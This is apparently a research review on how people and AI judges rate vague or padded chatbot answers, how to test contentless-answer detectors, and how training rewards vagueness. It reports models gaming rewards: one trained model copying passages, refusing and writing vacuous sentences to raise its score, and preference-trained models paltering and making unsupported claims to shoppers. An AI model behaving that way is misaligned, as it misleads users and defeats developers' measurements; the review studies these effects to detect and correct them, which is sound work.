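Even people without expert knowledge can recognise a plainly empty explanation, though expertise helps. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, some of them circular. One of these findings was that people overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Novices, neuroscience students and experts all preferred the good explanations. But when the researchers added an irrelevant remark about brain scans, the novices and students, unlike the experts, found the explanations more satisfying, especially the circular ones.

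Experts may find padded answers more readable even when they notice the padding. In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 hardware engineers compared models' answers with human answers that the askers had accepted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The engineers called 69.1% of the models' answers verbose, compared with 5.8% of the accepted ones, and judged that 49% of the models' answers did not fully cover the accepted solution. Yet for readability they preferred the model's answer on 58.3% of the 363 questions and the accepted one on 35.1%.

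The engineers could see which answer came from a model, so they may have expected it to be verbose. They also answered separate questions about padding and readability, and a single overall score would have hidden the difference between those answers. Experts can also disagree in their overall verdicts, as the copy-editors did about slop.

The evidence on whether more time helps raters is weaker. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.30 to rate a pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour. That implies less than a minute and a half for a typical pair, and some prompts included a whole news article. Such a pace encourages raters to rely on length and tone. But *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), in which people checked factual claims with various kinds of help, found almost no correlation between time taken and accuracy (0.099). Among those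 who read a model's explanation, slower people tended to be less accurate (−0.539). People chose their own pace, so the slow ones may have been struggling. Only an experiment that assigns reading times at random could show whether more time helps.

Side-by-side comparison helps raters notice missing content when one answer supplies what the other lacks. A reader who sees "stand the stems in water" next to "choose suitable conditions" can tell what the second is missing. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, but they also tended to mark it as factually wrong, although the mismatch had no bearing on its facts. A low opinion of an answer can therefore lower its ratings on every criterion, including unrelated ones.

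Raters still prefer longer answers when they compare two, and this preference is clear in the Arena votes. Arena users can press a "both bad" button when neither answer is good, and they did so in 14.7% of the English comparisons that Caoui counted. Testers should offer the same choice and report how often raters use it.

Raters may also disagree about what "more specific" means. For *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), four people judged which of two prompts was more specific, or whether they were equal. Any two of them agreed 45.3% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. The disagreement was milder than that figure suggests, because the group split evenly between the two prompts in only one of the 50 pairs. In 13 pairs, it split evenly over whether to call a tie. These were prompts, not answers, but a tester could expect similar trouble with the word "specific". It is safer to ask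 whether the answer names a temperature, a dose or a next step.

Having a stake in learning the content had the clearest effect on students' ratings in the research that followed the Dr Fox lecture. In 1982 Herbert Marsh and John Ware reanalysed an experiment in which some students knew beforehand that they would take a test and earn rewards for correct answers. Among these students, expressive delivery raised only the ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while fuller content raised the ratings of the lecturer's knowledge and organisation. Without the reward, expressiveness influenced the other ratings as well.

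People who act on an answer notice some of its faults and miss others. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants carried out computer-security tasks with a chatbot's advice. Those who could see that its menu directions were wrong trusted it less. Others did not question invented advice that had no visible effect on the screen. Some followed bad advice despite saying they distrusted the chatbot, including one who opened two firewall ports.

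People who try to follow an instruction should catch an empty one more easily than a plausible false one. Someone who tries to follow "configure your firewall appropriately" will discover that they don't know which setting to change. A rater who only reads the sentence may think it sensible.

### A rating procedure

The procedure below is a proposal. Its parts draw on the studies above, but the evidence for them comes from separate experiments.

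1. **Record what the rater already knows.** The tester asks the question first and has the rater write down what they would do. Raters should be people who might really ask it, because an expert who knows the answer can't learn it. Experts can check separately whether the answer is true.
2. **Ask what the rater learned.** After reading the answer, the rater writes down one thing they now know that they did not know before, or "nothing". *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of a shopping chatbot, used a simpler measure, agreement with the statement "I learned new information about laptop aspects through the chatbot." Asking for the actual information is better, because people can agree with such a statement out of politeness.
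3. **Have the rater use the answer.** The tester sets a task that depends on it, with no other sources to hand, and pays a small bonus for success. The options include "I still can't tell".
4. **Reveal the correct solution and ask again.** *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) measures people's trust in a chatbot, and whether they think it gave enough information, both before and after they see the correct response. A large drop suggests that the wording had made the answer seem better than it was.
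5. **Collect reasons.** The rater copies out the passage that helped most, or describes what was missing.

For the basil question, the task could be to pick one of the eight storage methods. A control group would see only the question. The figures in this table are invented.

| What the group read | Right method | Wrong method | "I still can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 20% | 30% | 50% |
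| Vague answer | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Specific, correct answer | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Specific, false answer | 5% | 85% | 10% |

The vague answer barely changes people's choices, while the false one leads them to choose wrongly with confidence. The control group shows how much people can work out without an answer.

Hosking and colleagues warn that people's explanations of their own ratings are unlikely to reveal all their biases. For example, someone who prefers a long answer may sincerely call it "thorough". A tester can check that reason by asking the rater to copy out a passage that supports it. If the rater can copy out only "check the leaves often", they probably praised the answer because it was long.

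The order of the questions also affects scores. When people checked an answer against a list of particular errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had not seen the list. To learn what users ordinarily prefer, a tester should therefore collect overall scores from a separate group that has not seen the list. A tester can also use this effect to get scores that reflect content, by first asking raters what they learned from the answer.

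One rating per answer is too few. Goldberg and colleagues modelled each score as the sum of the review's quality, the evaluator's general leniency and a remainder particular to that evaluation. For evaluators from outside the original review process, leniency varied 0.44 times as much as quality, and the remainder 1.47 times as much. If *n* different people rate each answer, the share of the variation in average scores that comes from quality is:

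share = 1 / (1 + 1.91/*n*)

This gives 34% for one rater, 72% for five and 84% for ten. Ratings of chatbot answers may vary more or less than ratings of peer reviews, so a tester should re-estimate these figures from a pilot.

Adding raters cancels out only individual quirks. If nearly everyone adds half a point for padding, the average of a thousand ratings will still include that half point, and the formula will count it as quality. The task is less prone to this problem because padding doesn't help anyone choose a method. But the task credits only the information needed to complete it. An answer that explains how to freeze basil would look empty if all eight options were about fresh leaves, so the tester should write the options before seeing any answers and let raters add a method of their own.

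## Testing a detector and setting a threshold

Human raters reward padding, as the padded-review trial showed, so a detector can agree with them and still give padded answers higher scores. A tester therefore also needs to take real answers, remove content from some copies, add empty words to others, and score every version. Scores should fall when content is removed and should not rise when only empty words are added. Xu and colleagues (2026) call removing content a degradation and adding empty words a manipulation. They used both to compare measures and model judges on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions.

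### Emptying and padding real answers

| Change | Type | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Degradation | An answer to a different question takes its place |
| Sentence deletion | Degradation | Every other sentence goes |
| Deletion and completion | Degradation | A model fills the gaps, using only the sentences that remain |
| Surface report | Degradation | A model writes a new answer from weak context, such as a paper's abstract, the opening of a news story or the question alone |
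| Compression | Degradation | A model shortens it severely, for example to a tenth of its length |
| Opinion flip | Degradation | The verdict is reversed and the topic words stay |
| Rephrasing | Manipulation | A model rewrites it with the same meaning |
| Meaningless elongation | Manipulation | The same empty sentences follow every answer |
| Positive or negative shift | Manipulation | The tone becomes more or less favourable |
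| Noncommittal shift | Manipulation | Each claim becomes a hedged one |
| Extreme shift | Manipulation | Each claim takes its strongest form |

For the useful basil answer, the "delicate herb" sentence could serve as a surface report. An elongated version might add "There are several points to consider here, and each deserves attention." A noncommittal version would change "keep them out of the fridge" to "the fridge may not always be ideal".

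That last change fits oddly with the other manipulations. In one of the paper's examples, "the method is effective" becomes "the method may have some merit", which rules out much less. Xu and colleagues count a measure as passing if its score does not rise after this change. A detector of contentless answers should meet a stricter standard by giving the weaker version a lower score.

A tester could run the procedure in five steps:

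1. Collect about 200 real answers, with their questions, from the models that the detector will monitor.
2. Make a changed copy of each answer for each test, and read a sample to check that the change did what it should.
3. Score the original and the copy separately. Judges that see two answers together seldom call a tie. In a benchmark of long answers, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *LFQA-E*, found that the best judge recognised only 9.2% of the English pairs that people had called ties.
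4. Calculate the average change and divide it by the typical spread of the scores, so that measures on different scales are comparable.
5. Compare the result with limits fixed in advance.

The calculation in step 4 is:

*d* = (mean after − mean before) / √((SD after² + SD before²) / 2)

In Xu and colleagues' tests, a measure passes on a degradation if its average score falls by a statistically significant amount, and on a manipulation if its average score does not rise significantly. The second rule favours noisy measures, because their increases are harder to detect. One measure's score for news summaries rose by 0.12 standard deviations after elongation, with a margin of error of 0.13, so it passed even though the true increase could be as large as 0.25. It is safer to set a maximum tolerable increase, such as 0.1 standard deviations, and require the upper end of the margin of error to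 stay below it.

The two kinds of test also have to be read together, because a program that gave every answer the same score would pass every manipulation test and fail every degradation test.

### How judges and measures did

The first four number columns show rank correlations with human ratings. The last two count failures, out of 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. GEM estimates how much an answer helps a language model predict a reference answer. The report-level measure is Robertson and Koyejo's TVD-MI, which uses a model's judgments of whether two whole texts concern the same item.

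| Scorer | Student reviews, set 1 | Student reviews, set 2 | News summaries | Medical answers | Degradations missed | Manipulations rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
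| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| Report-level measure | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level measure | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

A judge has the highest correlation in every column, so a tester who looked only at agreement with people would choose a judge. The better judges also detect missing content about as well as the best measure does. Sonnet missed four reports and the statement-level measure missed three, all of them surface reports. The judges and the measure differ much more on the manipulations.

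All four judges gave text higher scores after it was rewritten to be noncommittal, on all five datasets where Xu and colleagues tried this. On long-form questions the increase ranged from 0.30 standard deviations for Sonnet to 0.79 for GPT-4o mini. Extreme versions of the same answers also gained, by 0.18 to 0.62, so the increases don't show that the judges favor hedging. On the first set of student reviews, the three newer judges raised scores by 0.12 to 0.16 for noncommittal versions and by 0.09 to 0.14 for plain rephrasings. The judges probably rewarded the polish that a model adds whenever it rewrites something, but the scores still didn't fall when the claims became weaker.

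Meaningless padding fooled the judges in only 7 of 28 tests, and Sonnet scored padded hotel summaries 0.52 lower. But fixed filler is an easy test, so a judge that passes it may still reward padding written to suit the question.

Five of GEM's seven failures were on reviews from ICLR, the machine-learning conference. Rephrasing raised GEM's score on ICLR reviews by 0.07, compared with 0.25 for Sonnet. It had not raised GEM's score in the 2024 tests by Xu and colleagues. The results probably differ because the 2026 prompt also let the model reorganise the review. Passing the test therefore shows only that a detector can handle changes no stronger than those tested.

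The report-level measure resisted every manipulation but missed 15 degradations. An answer can lose half its sentences and still concern the same subject. On medical answers, severe compression even raised the measure's score by 0.34.

### The statement-level measure

Xu and colleagues derived the statement-level measure from the report-level one by having a model check the reference's statements one at a time. Its score is:

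score = share of the matched reference's statements supported − average share supported in unrelated references

In the experiments, each answer had one matched reference and four unrelated ones from the same group of tasks, such as questions on the same broad topic.

In this example with invented figures, the reference for the runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours has five statements, about pace, weekly mileage, long runs, rest before the race and food during it. The four unrelated references answer other questions about running and contain 20 statements in all.

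| Answer | Matched statements supported | Unrelated statements supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific plan | 3 of 5 | 1 of 20 | 0.55 |
| Specific plan with filler | 3 of 5 | 1 of 20 | 0.55 |
| "Train consistently and recover properly" | 1 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 0 |

A lenient model might count "recover properly" as support for resting before the race, but it would also count the phrase for other running questions, so the phrase wouldn't raise the answer's net score.

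Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded 20 of the 30 manipulations as a judge giving a rating, but none when Xu and colleagues used it to check statements for this measure. Because the model was the same in both roles, the gain in robustness came from the narrower question and the subtraction.

The measure cannot detect padding, because adding filler doesn't change the score. It also barely detects hedging. Rewriting answers to be noncommittal lowered the score significantly on three of the five datasets, by at most 0.19 standard deviations. The measure doesn't penalize a false claim if the reference doesn't cover the point. Its correlations with human ratings are too low for it to replace a judge, so it is more useful as a second opinion on answers that a judge has scored highly.

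### Whether the surface reports were really worse

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the surface reports. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher or lower two other judges scored them than the originals.

| Material | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel summaries | −2.51 | −1.28 |
| Student reviews, set 2 | −1.65 | −1.52 |
| ICLR reviews | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| News summaries | +0.28 | +0.12 |
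| Long-form questions | +0.69 | +0.51 |
| Medical questions | +1.18 | +1.01 |

This result may mean that judges reward fluent emptiness on medical questions, or that the "degraded" answers were better. The theory allows the second explanation. By the data-processing inequality, reworking an answer cannot add information about the subject, but a surface report is a new text rather than a reworked answer. For a question, the weak context can be the question itself, which is usually all a chatbot gets. Haiku could then use everything it had learned about medicine, unless the prompt restricted it.

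The original answers could also be improved on. Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, collected them from 2024 systems built on models such as Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Reviewers judged 1,108 of the 1,200 answers acceptable, but an acceptable answer can still contain empty sentences. When one system was asked whether it was safe to take Sudafed after Afrin, it included the advice to "always consider individual patient factors", which the reviewers marked as unnecessary.

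The long-form answers came from forum users, exam candidates, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fan and colleagues left out stronger models because annotators would have found their answers harder to tell apart.

A news summary written from the opening of the story isn't necessarily worse either, since reporters put the main facts first. The summaries came from *SummEval* (2020), which collected outputs from systems released between 2017 and 2019. Its experts rated the first three sentences of an article as more relevant than the reference summaries and the summaries from 12 of the 16 other systems. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people also preferred the first three sentences to the references, partly because they were 50% longer. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) reports that annotators judged the reference summaries worse than the output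 of most automatic systems.

The pattern across the table fits this explanation. Haiku had no access to what hotel guests had said or what a student had proposed, and the judges marked its reports on these down heavily. The answer to a popular medical question could well have been in its training data.

The newer answers did not match the references much better than the older ones, which is some evidence that they did not contain much more of the expected content. The report-level measure changed by only −0.02 on medical answers and +0.02 on long-form ones, and the statement-level measure did not rise significantly on either. The judges may have rewarded clearer writing, or useful content that the references lacked. Both measures agree only weakly with human ratings of medical answers, so this evidence is not conclusive.

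So the rise of 1.18 is poor evidence that Sonnet rewards empty medical answers. The ICLR result is better evidence of a weakness, because neither judge lowered the score even though someone who has read only the abstract cannot check a paper's experiments.

A tester can avoid the ambiguity by having one model answer each question twice, once with the full material and once without it. The questions must depend on material that the model cannot already know, such as a company's internal records. Experts who don't know which answer is which should confirm, on a sample, that the answers written without the material are less informative.

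### From scores to flags

A threshold turns scores into decisions by flagging every answer that scores below it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are empty, and the detector catches 80% of the empty answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 80 empty answers and 90 good ones, so only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are right. In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are empty, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

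share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same detector's flags would be right 77% of the time if 30% of answers were empty, but 14% of the time if only 2% were. A tester therefore learns little about a detector's usefulness from its catch rate and false-alarm rate without knowing how common empty answers are.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The next table uses invented rates for the same 1,000 answers and assumes that reading a flagged answer takes one minute and that a missed empty answer wastes ten.

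| Threshold | Empty answers caught | False alarms | Flags | Flags that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 68 | 74% | 568 minutes |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 170 | 47% | 370 minutes |
| Loose | 95% | 30% | 365 | 26% | 415 minutes |

The middle threshold takes the least total time here, even though most of its flags are wrong. If each missed answer took up only three minutes, the strict threshold would take the least, at 218 minutes compared with 230 and 380 for the other two. False alarms do much more harm when a developer automatically deletes flagged answers than when a person reads them.

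Current measures may not reach the rates in the middle row. If scores for empty and good answers follow normal curves of equal width, their averages must be about 2.1 standard deviations apart for a detector to catch 80% of empty answers while wrongly flagging 10% of good ones. The statement-level measure separated surface reports of hotels from the originals by 0.84 standard deviations. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with that separation would catch 33%. Deleting every other sentence from the first set of student reviews lowered their average score by 0.25 standard deviations, a gap at which a detector would catch 15%.

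### Estimating how many answers are empty

The flag rate itself is a biased estimate of how common empty answers are. The example has a flag rate of 17% when the true share is 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from 1978 that removes this bias when the error rates are known. In the terms used here it is:

true share = (flag rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

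The bias also shrinks the measured differences between models. If 10% of one model's answers and 20% of another's are empty, the detector flags 17% and 24%, so the measured gap is seven points instead of ten.

In practice the tester has to estimate *c* and *f* from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With labels for 100 empty and 100 good answers, the method by Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval from about 0% to 17% for the true share. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because good answers are so common. Labelling 500 good answers instead of 100 narrows the interval to 5% to 15%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a pilot of about ten answers of each kind, then using the results to decide which kind to label more of.

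The correction cannot make up for too little data. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied it to the difference between two sets of responses and got a range from −0.146 to +0.197, so either set could have been ahead. The labelled answers must also resemble the ones the detector will see. A catch rate measured on answers emptied by deleting sentences may be much higher than the rate for naturally vague answers, which have no gaps. The degradation tests are good for rejecting a bad detector, but error rates should come from real answers.

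### Separate thresholds by question type

*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) collected 5,236 answers from language models and had people evaluate 2,079 of them. The question's category and the answer's length and style biased the automatic measures. A single threshold on such a measure would therefore produce different error rates for different kinds of questions and answers.

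Suppose good factual answers average 0.60 on some measure and good advice averages 0.35, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the detector flags scores below 0.30, it will wrongly flag about 2% of the good factual answers and 37% of the good advice. Lowering the threshold for advice to 0.16 reduces its false alarms to 10%, but the detector will also catch fewer empty answers. If it catches too few, advice needs a better detector, because no threshold can separate good and empty advice whose scores overlap heavily.

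Even if a detector had the same false-alarm rate for every type of question, its flags would not be equally reliable, because some types get more empty answers than others. A tester should also estimate the share of empty answers for each type.

Each extra category needs its own labelled answers. If a detector catches 16 of 20 empty answers in one category, its true catch rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A few broad categories, such as factual questions, advice and summaries, are safer than dozens of narrow ones. The tester should choose the thresholds on one set of labelled answers and report error rates from another, since thresholds fitted to a small set perform better on that set than on new answers.

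### Retesting after training

A detector's error rates can change once developers use its score to train a model, because training favours answers that the detector wrongly passes. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Copying Is Not Grounding*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that a checker judged the passages to support. They also counted vacuous sentences, which the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

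| Training | Supported sentences (the reward) | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Expected answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Reward and a penalty for moving far from the original model | 92.3% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward and a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

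The reward rose all three times while the answers gave less of the expected information, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. Without a penalty, the model copied from the passages and nearly stopped writing. Penalising copying made it refuse most questions and fill its answers with vacuous sentences.

Rewarding detail can encourage irrelevant facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that a model trained only for factual precision won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model, apparently because the facts it added were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the figure to 54.4%, but a heavy reward for detail lowered it to 45.7%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* later reproduced this method and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies. Filtering out such claims lowered measured precision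 by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers.

Error rates measured before training can hide a later drop in the detector's catch rate. Suppose that after training 10% of answers are still empty, but the model has learned to write them in a way that lets the detector catch only 30% of them, down from 80%. The flag rate falls from 17% to 12%. A tester who still assumes an 80% catch rate will calculate that only 3% of answers are empty and report a large improvement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that a judge's error rates carry over only if they are the same on the new answers as on the labelled ones, which is not the case here.

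After each substantial round of training, a tester should label a fresh sample, including answers that the detector passed, and estimate the rates again. The tester should also keep at least one other detector out of training. Pham and colleagues scored their models with two checkers and a judge that had played no part in the reward, and had people check some of the answers.

They also looked for sentences just within their limit for copying, where they would expect a model that had learned the limit to put them. After training with their own method, which gives no credit for copied or vacuous sentences, the share of these sentences just within the limit fell slightly, from 11.3% to 9.2%. The same check would work for a threshold on informativeness.

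A model in training may discover a manipulation that nobody listed, so testing a fixed set is not enough. Xu and colleagues recommend adding an adversary that searches for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. Another language model could do this by rewriting the same empty answer many times and keeping the versions that score best. Any version that passes reveals a flaw to fix before the detector's score is used as a reward.

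## Why training rewards vagueness, and how to correct it

A model learns to be vague if vague claims score higher on average than specific claims that might be wrong. Suppose a specific claim gets 1 point when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, its specific claims average 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4 points. A vague claim that always scores 0.5 does better, even though the specific claim would usually have been right.

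More generally, let *p* be the chance that the specific claim is right, *k* the points it loses when wrong, and *v* the points for the vague claim. Being specific pays when:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k* > *v*, or equivalently *p* > (*v* + *k*)/(1 + *k*)

With *v* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, the model should give a detail only if it is more than 75% sure of it.

Like any fixed reward for general claims, this one favours the least informative claim available. If a true general claim gets 0.5 and a false one loses 1, a model that is 90% sure someone's birthday falls in autumn averages 0.35 (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1) by saying "in autumn", but always gets 0.5 by saying "at some point in the year".

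When developers train on preferences, these numbers depend on how harshly raters punish the errors they notice and how much credit they give to safe generalities. The developers don't choose them. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. This is a conjecture, but a rater can look up a date and not a claim like "many factors play a part".

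### The opposite pull of right-or-wrong grading

Most benchmarks instead reward guessing. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so *v* and *k* are both 0, and any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than an honest general answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason models still make things up after training. In their example, a student who is unsure of a date bluffs with "September 30" instead of writing "Sometime in autumn". The season carries about 2 of the 8.5 bits in a full date, but it earns no points under right-or-wrong grading.

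Kalai and two of the three co-authors work for OpenAI. The four asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed used right-or-wrong grading. The tenth rated answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

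*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows how much this grading can hide. The paper applied several training methods to the same Llama model and asked each version 1,000 short factual questions. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34 | 154 | 812 | 3.4% | −120 |
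| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 3.2% | −85 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | −902 |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 5.2% | −482 |

FactGRPO ranks first on accuracy and FAITH second. FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers than the original model, but also 380 more wrong ones. Subtracting a point for each error puts FLAME first and FAITH last.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. At a *t* of 0.9, an error loses 9 points, so by the formula above, guessing raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds 90%. The scheme has no category for a partial answer such as "in autumn", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are not the only possibilities.

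A model can therefore learn to bluff when asked for someone's birthday and to be evasive when asked about a difficult colleague. The birthday question resembles a benchmark question with an answer key, but there is no key for questions about a colleague, so training has to rely on a reward model or a judge to score the answers.

### Reward models choosing vague answers

To find out whether reward models prefer vague answers, Bharadwaj and colleagues needed pairs of answers that differed in vagueness and in little else. They made them in four steps:

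1. They collected 100 questions about research on language processing. People had written 78 of these for an earlier dataset, and the researchers generated 22 more on similar topics.
2. GPT-4o answered each question.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to sound comprehensive by touching on many aspects of the topic without giving detail on any.
4. GPT-4o rewrote the vague version again, this time going deeper into the most relevant aspect and keeping roughly the same length.

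The researchers compared the answers from steps 3 and 4. They excluded the original answer because rewriting leaves traces that a reward model might react to. They chose scientific questions because these clearly call for detail, which makes a preference for the vague version hard to defend.

They measured skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the vague answer higher, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's preference differs from that of most human labellers. The two can differ. If a reward model scores the vague answer higher in six pairs out of ten and most labellers prefer it in two, the model and the labellers disagree on four pairs if those two are among the six, and on eight if neither is.

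Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, chose the vague answer about 61% of the time on average. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, so they matched people's judgement no better than chance. When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, their choices also differed most from people's on vagueness and length.

Three of the paper's authors provided the human labels for vagueness because the questions required expert knowledge, while participants hired online labelled the other features. The authors knew what the study was testing and may have recognised the style of the rewrites. The published agreement rate implies that all three agreed on about 57% of the 98 pairs with a clear majority, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. They could still share a bias, so independent experts need to check the result.

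The paired answers also differed in more than vagueness. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a list of points under headings, from objectives to future directions, while the specific one is prose. In a separate test, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. Part of the 61% may reflect a preference for headings or for breadth. The specific answer in the example is also not very specific, since it names BERT and GPT but is mostly praise for how they understand context.

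Some of the reward models' preferences may come from their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list format, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Reward models seem to exaggerate such patterns. Across all five features in the study, the correlation between a feature's presence and the answer chosen was 0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

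### Length bias

A reward model that scores longer answers higher encourages padding, because an extra sentence raises the score whether or not it adds anything. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and answers that GPT-4o had lengthened without otherwise changing them. The reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time.

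The Arena votes, in which people favoured long answers, may differ because a naturally long answer often contains more information than its rival. The long answers here were mostly the same answer with more words. People may reward length as a sign of content and lose interest when the content stays the same, while reward models seem to learn to favour length itself.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists several studies in which preference models and automatic evaluators favoured longer responses. *BiasReducer* (2026) separates length bias from verbosity bias, which it defines as a preference for unnecessary or repetitive detail. Its test uses real Arena votes that went against the longer or more heavily formatted answer. This avoids artificial rewrites, but voters may have had other reasons for their choice.

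### Empty language after preference training

A reward model's preference matters only if it changes what the language model writes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared two small Llama models before and after preference training. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to truth, and looked for four kinds:

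- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent, persuasive language with no substance, such as "This red car combines style, charm, and adventure that captivates everyone."
- **Weasel words** are qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases."
- **Paltering** misleads with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns and omitting its high risks.
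- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

Empty rhetoric is closest to a contentless answer. Weasel words overlap with honest hedges, since the instructions to the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, listed "might" and "could" among the signs of weasel words.

The researchers used 1,200 scenarios in which an assistant helps a shopper choose a product, 2,400 in which it plays one of 100 advisory roles, and a set of political prompts. The table gives the reported increases after preference training, apparently in percentage points.

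| Scenarios | Empty rhetoric | Weasel words | Paltering | Unverified claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 39.8 | 26.8 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Advisory roles | 9.4 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 9.4 |
| Political prompts | 6.1 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |

All four kinds increased on all three datasets. The effect was largest in the shopping scenarios, possibly because they came from the same earlier project as the trained models. Satisfaction also rose, and more than 80% of the trained model's shopping answers earned the top rating.

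In one example, a shopper asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. Before training, the model replied that the product information did not specify the panel type for two of them and that the third was not OLED. After training, it replaced this useful admission of ignorance with sales talk, saying that the first two could offer "superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

However, the training also made the model more likely to make specific claims without evidence. When the product information did not show whether an item had the feature a shopper wanted, 20.9% of the Llama 3 model's answers before the training claimed that it did. After the training, 84.5% did. The share of answers that did not commit either way fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The training rewarded whatever pleased shoppers, which could be an empty compliment or a specific falsehood.

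Prompts can also make a model's answers vaguer without further training. Asking GPT-4o mini to reason before answering increased its empty rhetoric by 20.9%, and telling it to serve both the user and a company with its own interests produced a 16% increase.

When researchers asked 1,200 participants to judge 30 scenarios, with ten people for each scenario and kind of language, the participants barely agreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. On empty rhetoric, the AI judge, o3-mini, matched the majority in 70% of scenarios. It matched every time in the easy cases, where at least 80% of the participants agreed. In a follow-up study, participants agreed with the judge on empty rhetoric 96% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first,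 which probably swayed them.

These disagreements make the exact size of the increases uncertain. They don't easily explain why there was an increase at all, because the same judge assessed the answers from before and after training. For its errors to explain the increase, the judge would have to wrongly flag more answers after training, which is possible if the trained model wrote in a more promotional tone.

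Liang and colleagues also estimated how each kind of language affected the value that shoppers got from their choices, holding the other three constant.

| Kind of language | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | −0.58 | −0.53 |

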